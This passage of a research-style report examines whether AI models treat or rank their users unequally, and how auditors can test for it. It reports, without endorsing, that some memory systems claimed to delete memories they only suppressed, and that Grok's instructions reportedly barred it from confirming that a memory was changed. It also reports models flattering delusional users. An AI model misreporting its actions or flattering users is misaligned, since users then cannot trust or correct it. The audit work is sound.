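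The researchers had asked for these judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant grades its user while answering a question about ibuprofen. The evidence that systems assess users is strong for age prediction and misuse checks, but much weaker for ordinary conversation.

### 2. Some users are consistently worse off

The measured differences are often small, and the disadvantaged group varies from study to study. When different people are disadvantaged in different tasks, there is no stable ranking of users.

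Small differences can still add up. In the test of emotional understanding, the largest gap against disadvantaged users was about 5 percentage points, or one extra wrong answer in 20. Someone who asked ten questions a day would get an extra wrong answer every other day if the gap held for everything they asked, though no audit has shown that it does.

An average can also hide a serious loss. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real job applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose models assess applicants by how they play online games. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the company appeared to pass. But the ratio for Black applicants was clearly below 0.8 in about 11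 per cent of individual positions, and 31 per cent of Black applicants had applied for at least one of these. This is evidence that some people lose a lot, but it does not show that they lose everywhere.

The evidence on age supports the premise better. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose between two job applicants. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. After post-training, the changes by race and gender came largely from one or two models, but eight of the ten became less favourable to older applicants. Most of the models therefore shifted against the same group, but the study covered only one task, and the people being judged were job applicants rather than the assistant's own users.

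A service can leave some users worse off without giving them less. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that companion chatbots may do the most harm to people who are lonely, grieving or mentally ill, because these users form attachments and keep talking, which makes them commercially valuable. Uğuz concedes that whether this is discrimination is debatable. The essay identifies a harm that an audit of refusals and errors would miss, but it does not measure how companions treat vulnerable users compared with others.

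### 3. The treatment lasts and carries over

People used to give their employer, doctor and bank different facts about themselves. Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, observes in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that they now give the same assistant their work emails, blood test results and budget. Bogen asks what would stop the assistant from using all of this when someone wants career advice, or when their agent negotiates with a life insurer.

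Companies confine some judgements about users to one field, such as security. Memory is meant to carry information from one conversation to another, and this often helps the user.

In controlled tests, however, stored facts had effects even when they were irrelevant to the request, as with the hardship profiles and the shopping agents' tax emails. The researchers supplied the profiles, so these tests are evidence that information carries over, but not that a disadvantage lasts.

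Unequal treatment might last partly because a system can stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of a hiring platform. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing the profile and never collect evidence that the candidate is good. The same could happen with an assistant. Suppose ChatGPT notes that Joel prefers simple explanations and stops giving him detailed ones. He then has no detailed answers to react to, and his replies to the simple ones seem to confirm the note. This is plausible, but the audits of assistants have not followed users long enough to detect it.

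### 4. The treatment is unjustified

Many differences in how users are treated have a good reason. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission lets online platforms evaluate users' behaviour for safety or service quality, as long as the data is relevant and nobody suffers disproportionately. Providers can justify age prediction and security checks on these grounds. If an agent books a better seat for a wealthy traveller, its provider can at least argue that the agent was guessing what the traveller wants.

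One way to test a justification is to write the treatment down as a rule and ask whether the company could defend it publicly. It could defend "when unsure of a user's age, show the teenage version", but not "give slightly worse answers to people who have mentioned money trouble".

The company might reply that nobody adopted the second rule, and that an accident doesn't need the justification a policy does. This reply has some merit when only one company is involved. People with hyphenated surnames who are rejected by one landlord's software can rent elsewhere, but if every landlord buys the same software, they can't rent anywhere, and saying that the software just happens to work that way doesn't justify excluding them. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar worry in the work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who object to "algorithmic leviathans" even when the excluded people don't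 belong to any recognised social group.

The case for demanding a justification for accidental differences in treatment depends partly on how many services share them and how much is at stake. Giving some users a slightly worse recipe needs little justification even if every assistant does it, but giving them worse advice about a tenancy could lead to someone losing their home.

### 5. The same people lose repeatedly

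*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies **algorithmic monoculture**, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the same list. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would often have a different favourite from the first firm's, and that person is on average a better choice than the second name on a list. Each firm may still do best by using the algorithm, even though together they can hire worse people than if neither had used it.

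That is a loss for employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turn to the people whom the algorithms assess. They use the term "outcome homogenization" for the case where the same individuals get a bad result from every decision-maker, and they measure it as

H = (observed share of people who fail everywhere) / (share expected if failures were independent).

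Suppose three services have the same 1,000 users, and each gives 100 of them a bad answer. If the errors are independent, the expected number of people who get a bad answer from all three is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one person. If all three services use the same model and it always makes the same errors, the same 100 people get a bad answer from all three. In the middle row of the table, the services share a weakness that affects 50 people, and their other errors are independent.

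| Errors | Failed by each service | Failed at least once | Failed by all three | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 271 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly shared | 100 | 192 | 50 | 50 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A company that audits only its own service would find a 10 per cent failure rate in every row. When services share errors, many people experience no failures and the failures fall on the same few people.

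Studies find that different models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The pattern predates chatbots. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) finds that groups of three deployed models were all right or all wrong about the same case more often than they would be if their errors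 were independent.

In experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, sharing training data usually made models fail the same people more often. But in an image task, the failures of models built on one shared foundation model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. The experiments also showed more homogenisation among individuals than among racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every model fails.

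Hiring provides the best evidence of what this does to people. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten, more than chance would produce. By contrast, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Bone and colleagues tested ten models and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of them usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, about 1 per cent of applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it, when they excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Most of the overall increase came from closer agreement about qualifications,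 which an employer would want, but the gap between age groups comes from bias.

Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results and uses them again for other employers for up to 330 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have no published arrangement for sharing user records, so a flag on Joel's ChatGPT account should not affect how Claude treats him. This lack of sharing distinguishes assistants from a state blacklist and makes the hiring data a poor guide to them.

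Two companies can still treat someone alike without exchanging information about them. If both companies' models respond badly to Joel's dialect, he will get similar treatment from each whenever he writes in it. The companies can also use the same supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona for identity checks, so a person whose document Persona cannot read might fail the check at both.

**A fixed number of places.** Hedden and Raghavan object that monoculture does not necessarily exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire a different person from a pool of 100, ten people are left without a job however the firms choose. A candidate rejected by one firm may also be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the first firm's runner-up may rank highest among those who remain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no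 grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

This objection is a good one for the job market, but it doesn't apply well to assistants. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. They find this unrealistic because it assumes extra jobs. But good answers aren't scarce like jobs. When a chatbot refuses Joel, nobody else gets his answer, and a different model might have helped him without making anyone worse off. Overall welfare can also be high even if the same few people lose out every time.

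Users can also try another assistant, which may get them past a refusal. A broad enough search would have helped even with pymetrics. When 939 applicants were tested on 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52.

Switching helps less when the alternatives are more alike. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. A pymetrics applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

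Switching also takes effort. Bogen expects companies to use personalisation to keep customers, since otherwise people could easily move to whichever company had the better model. Hanna would first have to notice that something was wrong, and if she then left ChatGPT, she might have to explain her pregnancy, job and preferences again.

**Shared standards of conduct.** Different models can judge people by the same standards, just as they can make the same factual errors. Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who repeatedly chose whether to help one another. Helping lowered the helper's payoff and raised the recipient's by five times as much. Everyone else watched each choice and updated the reputation of the person who made it, following rules like those the models had used. People tended to copy whichever strategy earned the highest payoff.

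Under all four rules in the table, helping someone with a good reputation counts as good and refusing to help them counts as bad. The rules differ in how they rate someone who deals with a person of bad reputation. The last column gives the level of cooperation, where 1 is the maximum.

| Rule | Helping a person of bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
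| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Shunning does worst because bad reputations spread by contact, as in the Danish landlord example. Most of the models fell between simple standing and image scoring. Llama 3.3 70B, which was close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when everyone agreed on each person's reputation, but almost none when people kept their own opinions of one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, did moderately well in both settings.

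A single shared standard can therefore sustain cooperation if the rule is good, but a bad rule does more damage when everybody uses it. These results come from a simulation in which people cannot leave and no one receives worse answers from an assistant. They would matter most if many platforms let a language model decide which members to trust.

There is good evidence that models make similar errors, but much less that several assistants give the same users worse service, because researchers have mostly compared how models answer exam questions and assess job applicants.

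### 6. The people affected cannot see or contest it

Companies can show a good deal of openness, since they publish the rules for many access tiers, offer some appeals, and let users inspect and delete memories.

Memory controls do not always work as users would expect. When Bogen's team tested them on several products, a system sometimes reported that it had removed a memory, but further questioning revealed that the memory was only being suppressed. A reader could not reproduce this problem in ChatGPT, so it may not be common. Bogen also reports that the standing instructions for Grok, xAI's assistant, prohibited it from ever confirming that it had changed or forgotten a memory.

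Even a perfect memory page would show Hanna only her own record, not the answers Joel gets. Users can contest an access tier more easily because they usually know that something has happened, even if the company doesn't fully explain it.

Hedden and Raghavan argue in favour of monoculture that discrimination is easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm than when it arises from many algorithms interacting. But finding it requires access to data. The pymetrics study depended on an agreement that gave independent researchers the company's data, and the bias against Black applicants appeared only when they analysed each position separately. An assistant's users have no comparable access.

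### Four cases under the European definition

Four cases resemble a social score, but none clearly meets every condition of the ban. Companies that openly classify people usually use data relevant to the decision, and when an assistant does use unrelated data, it is hard to identify anything that counts as a score.

| Condition | Remembered hardship | Adult treated as a minor | Researcher refused access | Agent offers dearer goods |
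|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluates or classifies people | Doubtful | Yes | Only if AI does the assessing | Doubtful |
| Over a period of time | Probably | Yes | Depends on the data | Disputed |
| Based on behaviour or traits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leads to worse treatment | Small and hard to trace | Yes | Yes, compared with approved users | Clearest if the user asked for the cheapest |
| Unrelated data, or treatment unjustified or disproportionate | Yes, unrelated | Probably not | Probably not | Probably unrelated |

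Suppose ChatGPT has noted over several months that Hanna is in debt, and as a result it gives her worse answers to questions that have nothing to do with her debts. The notes concern a personal characteristic and extend over time. Her lawyer would argue that "struggling financially" is a label, and that the Commission accepts labels as scores. The company would reply that it uses the system to answer questions, not to evaluate Hanna, and that the note doesn't rank her against anyone.

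The company probably has the better argument, because the Commission's wording still requires someone to use the system for evaluation or classification. Hanna would also struggle to prove causation. The experiments measured an average gap over many questions, using profiles far more detailed than a note about debt. That average would not show which of her answers had suffered, though the law can apply to a system that is only capable of causing the harm.

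ChatGPT's age prediction clearly meets most of the conditions. It classifies Joel, an adult, as a minor based on his activity over time, and restricts his service. But it probably falls outside the ban because the company uses his behaviour on ChatGPT to decide which version of ChatGPT he gets, has a good reason to protect teenagers, and restores full access once he proves his age.

Lawyers could disagree about whether it is proportionate to restrict an adult who has no suitable document or cannot complete a face scan. The argument that it is disproportionate would be stronger against Anthropic, which withholds the whole service. But if an adult is mistaken for a minor because an app store has the wrong birth date, the ban on social scoring is unlikely to apply, because Anthropic has checked a single recorded fact and has not evaluated anyone's behaviour over time.

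OpenAI might refuse a freelance security researcher's application for Daybreak Blue. If employees read the application and decide, there may be no AI evaluation to prohibit. If software does most of the assessment, a single check of her identity and qualifications still looks like the one-off event that the Danish agency would allow. A refusal based on months of flagged conversations would be closer to what the ban prohibits, although her conduct in security work is relevant to a security tool and she would keep the standard service.

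A firm would have a weaker claim than hers, because the ban protects people but generally not companies. Her best argument is that the refusal is unjustified, and OpenAI would have to answer that argument if an authority investigated. She might do better under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions if she could show that the refusal seriously affected her livelihood.

An agent reads a user's tax return and recommends more expensive flights. Income is a personal characteristic, and a traveller would not normally expect a tax return to affect a flight search. But the agent never states that the user is rich. It also makes only one set of recommendations, from documents that may cover a whole year. The Danish and European readings of "a period of time" differ on such a case.

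The harm depends on the request. If the user asked only for a flight, a more expensive one with a better seat may be what they want, and the company could compare the recommendation to lawful advertising based on a customer's preferences. That defence fails if the user asked for the cheapest flight, as in the test that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. Even then, the airline charges everyone the same fare, so this isn't quite the unfair differential pricing that the Commission describes. Consumer law may suit the case better. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices can apply when scoring misleads consumers or distorts their economic behaviour. A user who overpays because an agent presented an expensive ticket as a cheap one could argue that the scoring did both.

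## How to test whether an assistant ranks its users

Hanna would struggle to prove that a note about her debts had made her answers worse, because she never sees the answers she would have got without it. An auditor can get those answers with a paired audit, the method behind most of the findings on unequal treatment. A careless auditor can mistake chance for discrimination, or miss a real difference by revealing the user's identity in a way that real users never would.

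### Setting up a paired audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant gives manual workers worse advice than office workers. The auditor needs requests for which occupation should make no difference, such as what to do when a landlord keeps a deposit over a scratched worktop. Back pain would be a poor topic, because a bricklayer and an accountant may need different advice. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) limited their medical questions to cases where the right advice doesn't depend on race or gender. Their salary questions included the job, city, education and experience, so the model had no legitimate reason to guess anything else about the user.

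Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, used medical questions that doctors had checked in the same way. They acknowledge, however, that extreme tiredness and nausea can signal a heart attack in many women and may be less urgent for most men. An audit could therefore count some medically appropriate differences between answers as bias.

The auditor then decides how the assistant will learn the user's occupation, for example from a stored note or an earlier conversation, and keeps the wording of the request, the model, the plan and the settings the same. Keeping the wording the same is hardest when testing dialect, because the wording is what reveals the dialect. Haq and Saldías changed as little as possible. They added "I'ma" for African American English or the particle "lah" for Singaporean English, and kept the keywords of the request.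 Their edits kept the requests equally difficult, but native speakers may not write that way.

An audit also needs two controls. In the first, the assistant knows nothing about the user. In the second, it has an irrelevant fact, such as that the user keeps a houseplant, in a note about as long as the one giving the user's occupation. Without the second control, the auditor cannot tell whether the occupation changed the answer or whether any note would have.

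Each request should start a new conversation, because earlier requests can affect later results. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, and the second set of results included shops in Hawaii. Matching requests should also be sent at nearly the same time, because a company can update its model during a test. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) held back each set of matching requests until every session was ready, then sent them all within seconds.

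The number of answers needed depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. A common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where n is the number of answers per group, p the share of good answers and d the gap. If 80 per cent of answers are good, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 1,000 answers per group, and a gap of 1 point takes about 25,000. The rule assumes independent answers, so the auditor should ask many different questions. A thousand answers about one scratched worktop would reveal little about tenancy advice in general.

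Graders then score the answers without knowing which user received them. For each gap in scores, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the assistant treated everyone alike. Researchers often count a gap as real if its p-value is below 0.05. But four occupations form six pairs, and testing each pair on 20 tasks makes 120 comparisons. Even if the assistant treated everyone alike, about six of the p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance.

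Wang, Baumann and colleagues made 63 comparisons and used a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i / m,

where i is its position in the list. That gap and all those before it count as real. Suppose five comparisons give 0.004, 0.012, 0.034, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first two gaps survive, although four of the p-values are below 0.05. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the gaps that an audit reports.

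### Subtracting the differences that chance produces

Identical requests often get different answers. Auditors of search engines faced this problem long before chatbots became popular, because search results also vary with updates, data centres and company experiments. Hannák and colleagues ran duplicate accounts with identical settings and treated the differences between them as noise. Among 200 real Google users, 11.7 per cent of results still differed because of personalisation. When the researchers varied one feature at a time on accounts they had created, only location and being logged in had an effect larger than the noise.

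The Princeton researchers applied the same idea to ChatGPT's answers about the midterm elections. Their excess difference, E, is the average gap between personalised and plain answers minus the average gap between two plain answers.

Suppose graders score answers to Joel's question about his deposit from 0 to 10. Two answers without memory score 7 and 8, and two answers that use a note about his job score 5 and 6. The scores with and without the note differ by 2 on average, and the two scores without memory differ by 1, so E is 2 − 1 = 1.

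E measures how much the note changes the answers, but not whether it makes them worse. If the answers with the note had scored 9 and 10, E would also have been 1. The auditor therefore also needs the difference between the average scores, which is −2 in the original case and +2 in this one. With so few answers, either figure could be due to chance, so the auditor averages them over many questions and users. To compare bricklayers with accountants, the auditor can take the gap between answers to the two groups and subtract the usual gap between two answers to the same kind of user.

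### Several ways to signal the same group

Many audits use a single signal, such as a first name, and then draw conclusions about a whole group. Weeber and colleagues tested whether the choice of signal matters. They gave seven models 1,666 questions, including requests for medical and legal advice, and signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways:

- a name in the user's message
- a name in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation
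- an explicit statement in the user's message, such as "I am a woman"
- an explicit statement in the system prompt
- an earlier conversation between a real person and a chatbot
- an earlier conversation that a language model had written.

Eight tasks and three traits gave 24 comparisons for each signal. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 comparisons, while names in the system prompt did so in only one. Real conversations, the most natural signal, produced differences in nine. Only two of those nine comparisons had another signal that led to the same conclusion about which groups differed, and it was a different signal each time.

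The direction of the bias could also depend on the signal. On two of the tasks, real conversations often led to higher scores for Black users and lower ones for white users, while explicit statements had the opposite effect. Someone who tested only one signal could have reported bias against either group, depending on which signal they chose.

Weeber and colleagues used five real conversations for each group and did not control their topics, so a difference between groups may reflect what a few people happened to discuss. Explicit statements of a user's group may also be more realistic than they seem, because an assistant's memory can contain a note of the user's gender, even though people seldom announce it before asking about a landlord.

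Tonneau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 14.8 million prompts. They measured how each signal changed a model's answers compared with no signal. The patterns of change correlated at about 0.98 when they used the same kind of signal for Black and white users, but only at about 0.66 when they signalled the same group in different ways. Dialect had the least in common with the other signals. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable.

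One group can get worse answers than the other even when the correlation is 0.98. If a model gave Black users salaries exactly $1,000 lower than white users, the two patterns could still match perfectly. The figure suggests that much of what an audit measures is the effect of adding a name or a conversation, whichever group it points to. An auditor should therefore use at least two signals that occur in the real product and report the results for each separately, since an average could hide a gap that favors one group under one signal and the other group under another.

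### From one gap to a ranking

To find out whether gaps on separate tasks form a ranking, the auditor orders the groups by response quality on each task and checks whether the orders agree. The table uses invented data, and 1 marks the best-served group.

| Task | Accountants | Teachers | Bricklayers | Cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy advice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medical questions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
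| Spreadsheets | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

**Kendall's W** measures the agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every task puts the groups in the same order:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Here m is the number of tasks and n the number of groups. S is the sum of the squared differences between each group's total and the average total, which is 7.5. So

S = (−3.5)² + (−1.5)² + 0.5² + 4.5² = 35

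and

W = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) ≈ 0.78.

Three tasks are weak evidence of a consistent ranking, even though the agreement looks strong. If the assistant put the groups in a random order on each task, W would be at least this high about 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who tried several ways of grouping occupations could easily find such a result by chance.

Using more tasks makes it much easier to distinguish a ranking from chance. Suppose an audit compares only bricklayers and accountants, and the accountants get better answers on 17 of 20 tasks. W is only 0.49, but if each task were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 400 audits. The tasks also need to cover different subjects. Tenancy, employment contracts and consumer rights are all legal subjects, so one stereotype about who understands the law could affect all three and look like a general ranking.

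W uses only the order of the groups, so it would be the same whether the cleaners' answers were slightly worse or dangerously wrong. The auditor should therefore report the size of the gaps alongside W. Groups should be treated as tied when the gap between them is no larger than the noise, and the formula for W then needs a small correction. The auditor should also repeat the audit some weeks later to check whether the ranking lasts.

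### Developer interfaces and real products

Most researchers send their requests through an API, an interface that lets a program use the model directly. This method is cheap and fast, but it leaves out much of the software that users encounter in the chat product.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests run through the API with tests run on ChatGPT's website. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half by each route. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. On the website it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so an auditor could not correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

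The results also changed with time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of GPT-5 through the API with another project's results from August, using the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name, so an audit needs to record the test date as well as the model name.

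Wang, Baumann and colleagues found a similar problem on ordinary test questions. Across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat product than through the API. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5 points on one test, but in the chat product Haiku was slightly ahead. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made the API's answers about as variable as the product's but hardly reduced the gap in accuracy. The researchers could not confirm that the product and the API used exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models.

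In an audit of unequal treatment, a lower score for everyone would not matter much if the gap between bricklayers and accountants stayed the same. The researchers switched memory off and did not compare groups of users, so it is unknown whether the gap would. Shopping advice gives some reason to doubt it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) finds that ChatGPT's product recommendations relied mainly on editorial and review sites in the consumer version, but shifted towards manufacturers and brands through the API.

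### Invented users and real ones

With invented users, testers can change one trait at a time, but these users may be more extreme or more consistent than real people. Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared real and simulated users in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the same prompts through the API, both without user information and with three kinds of simulated user.

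The real users got much more varied answers. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time through the API but 35 per cent of the time in real accounts. Some of that difference may not come from personalisation, since chat products and APIs differ even when memory is off. The answers to simulated users with a written profile came closest to those the real users got, but were often even more varied. A test with written profiles could therefore exaggerate how differently an assistant treats its real users.

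Zhang, Liu and August warn that invented users and automatic graders can also make personalisation look better than it is. Real accounts, however, differ in almost everything at once. If bricklayers get worse answers than accountants when each group uses its own accounts, the cause could be their jobs, their spelling or what they asked last month. The disparity would still be real, and tests with invented users could then look for the cause. The Princeton researchers switched memory on and off within each real account, which at least isolates the effect of memory.

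### Graders that make mistakes

An auditor with thousands of long answers will probably use another language model to grade them. This works well when there is a correct answer to compare with, but judging whether an assistant made good use of what it knew about the user is much harder. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests five models as judges on 403 scenarios of this kind. The judges were unreliable even when given the user's full history. When an answer ignored something relevant about the user, they often flagged a problem but labeled the answer too personal. Humans did much better, and the models improved when they compared two answers instead of scoring one on its own.

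The order in which two answers appear can influence a judge that compares them. In OpenAI's study of names, Eloundou and colleagues had the judge assess each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

Human graders also disagree. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the correlation between two research assistants' ratings of individual behaviours was only 0.41, and each agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. The study's main conclusions were the same whoever did the grading, and it is useful to check for this in any audit.

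An auditor can't rely on people's preferences to decide whether changes in answers are harmful or helpful, either. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators preferred answers with memory to those without it for GPT and Claude, but not for Gemini. An audit that treats every change as harmful, or every one as helpful personalisation, will be wrong about some assistants.

### Swapping or removing a memory

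An auditor who has found a difference will want to know which memory caused it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to find out. The benchmark pairs a set of memories with a request that the memories should not influence. In one case, an experienced software engineer who dislikes daily meetings asks what to include in a proposal for a team's workflow. Models tended to praise the engineer's expertise and repeat the engineer's opinion instead of giving a balanced answer.

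The failure rates are very high, with a median of 97 per cent across 18 models for agreeing with the user's stored beliefs. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary conversations.

In a smaller test, they replaced each set of memories with one from another case and left the request unchanged. The rate of such failures fell from 59–100 per cent, depending on the model, to 6–42 per cent. The models still had memories to read, so distraction alone cannot explain the original failures, and the content of the memories must have mattered.

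When the researchers also tested the models with the memories completely removed, about 30 per cent of the answers still counted as failures. Some models are agreeable without any memory, but the grading may also explain part of this result. The grader had access to the user's stored beliefs even when the model did not, so it may have counted answers that matched those beliefs by coincidence as agreement.

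*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the grading between two judges. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user is vegetarian, when the user had only asked about a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. The system writes one new request for which the memory should help, one for which it should make no difference, and one that could expose a mistake, such as a request for a steakhouse. It answers each request with and without the memory. One judge picks the better answer without seeing the memory, and the other checks whether the memory caused the change. The system counts the memory as harmful only if it changed the answer and the first judge preferred the answer written without it.

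Zhang, Ji and colleagues designed the method to decide which memories an assistant should save. Its decisions matched users' own in 75 per cent of cases, only slightly better than the 72 per cent that would have matched if it had saved everything. Separating the two judgements is still useful for an audit.

For questions with a correct answer, a simpler measure is enough. *Memadapter* (2026) uses the share of correct answers that become wrong when the model is given a memory. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway, so the noise adjustment applies here too. If 12 of 100 correct answers become wrong with the memory, and 5 become wrong when the auditor asks again without it, about 7 of the 12 failures are due to the memory.

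An auditor would test Hanna's case by asking the assistant the same questions about medicine, tenancy and spreadsheets with the note about her debts, with an unrelated note of the same length, and with no note. If the answers got worse in all three subjects only with the note about debts, that would be good evidence that the note was affecting answers to unrelated questions.

Removing a single note can miss an effect if the same information is stored elsewhere. Hanna's debts might also appear in an old chat or a letter from her bank, so the assistant could give the same answers as before. The auditor should then remove everything related to the debts at once, and inspecting the store first would help to find it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *MEMAUDIT* that good answers are no substitute for this inspection. They gave 50 simulated users 31 hidden traits each and tried to reconstruct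 those traits from what five memory systems had saved. The systems scored about 0.6 out of 1, although assistants completed nearly all their tasks even without a memory.

### What outsiders, companies and regulators can test

Outsiders can choose their own questions and publish results that embarrass the company, but they see only what a user sees. Companies can test every part of the system, but they decide for themselves what to publish.

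| Test | Outsiders | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request from different users | Yes, with test accounts or volunteers | Yes, on real requests | Yes, with test accounts |
| Effect of one memory | Partly, as copies may remain elsewhere | Yes | By requiring the company to run the test |
| Effect of a hidden flag on unrelated answers | Hardly | Yes | With access to the company's records |
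| Error rates of access tiers | Rough estimates from volunteers | Yes, with independent checks | By requesting and checking the company's figures |

Outsiders may also face legal obstacles. Wang, Baumann and colleagues released their tool for testing chat products, but warn that a company's terms of service may restrict automated use of its website, even for research. Companies can make outside tests easier, as OpenAI did by publishing the text that its models receive when a user fills in a profile. Researchers can use that text to simulate users with any profile.

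In the EU, data protection authorities can demand personal data and other information they need from a company. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce much of the AI Act, may also obtain products under a cover identity. A regulator could therefore audit an assistant while posing as an ordinary customer and compare its findings with the company's records.

Outsiders most clearly need help with measuring error rates. In the earlier invented example of age prediction, the system wrongly flagged 45 of 900 adults, or 5 per cent. An outside researcher with 400 adult volunteers would expect the system to flag about 20, and could place the true rate between roughly 3 and 7 per cent if the volunteers were typical of adult users. The researcher would need far more volunteers to tell whether the system flags night-shift workers more often than office workers.

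A company could underestimate its error rate by counting only successful appeals. If 30 of the 45 adults prove their age and the rest give up, the error rate appears to be 3.3 per cent. The ten teenagers whom the system missed have no reason to appeal, so they never show up in the figures. Checking the ages of a random sample of accounts would reveal both kinds of mistake, but the company would have to ask for a selfie or a passport from people it doesn't suspect of anything.

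### The privacy cost of finding unequal treatment

An auditor cannot compare how an assistant treats real users of different races, religions or health statuses without knowing who belongs to which group. A company that collected this information would hold the kind of sensitive profile that makes unequal treatment possible.

An auditor who swaps the names on existing requests never needs to know the race of the people who wrote them, but this method measures only the effect of the name. OpenAI's researchers also removed identifying details from the private chats and showed human raters only examples from public collections.

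Volunteers can supply the information themselves, as they did in the Princeton audit. Participants could read every answer and hide any part before sharing it, and the researchers used software to remove sensitive details. This protects people well, though the assistant's memory may have affected answers most for the people who hide the most.

A company might prefer to guess users' groups from their names or postcodes. Besides creating new sensitive data, this makes unequal treatment look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and the company puts a share e of each in the wrong group, then

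measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

With one person in five in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.

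## How developers can limit the ranking of users

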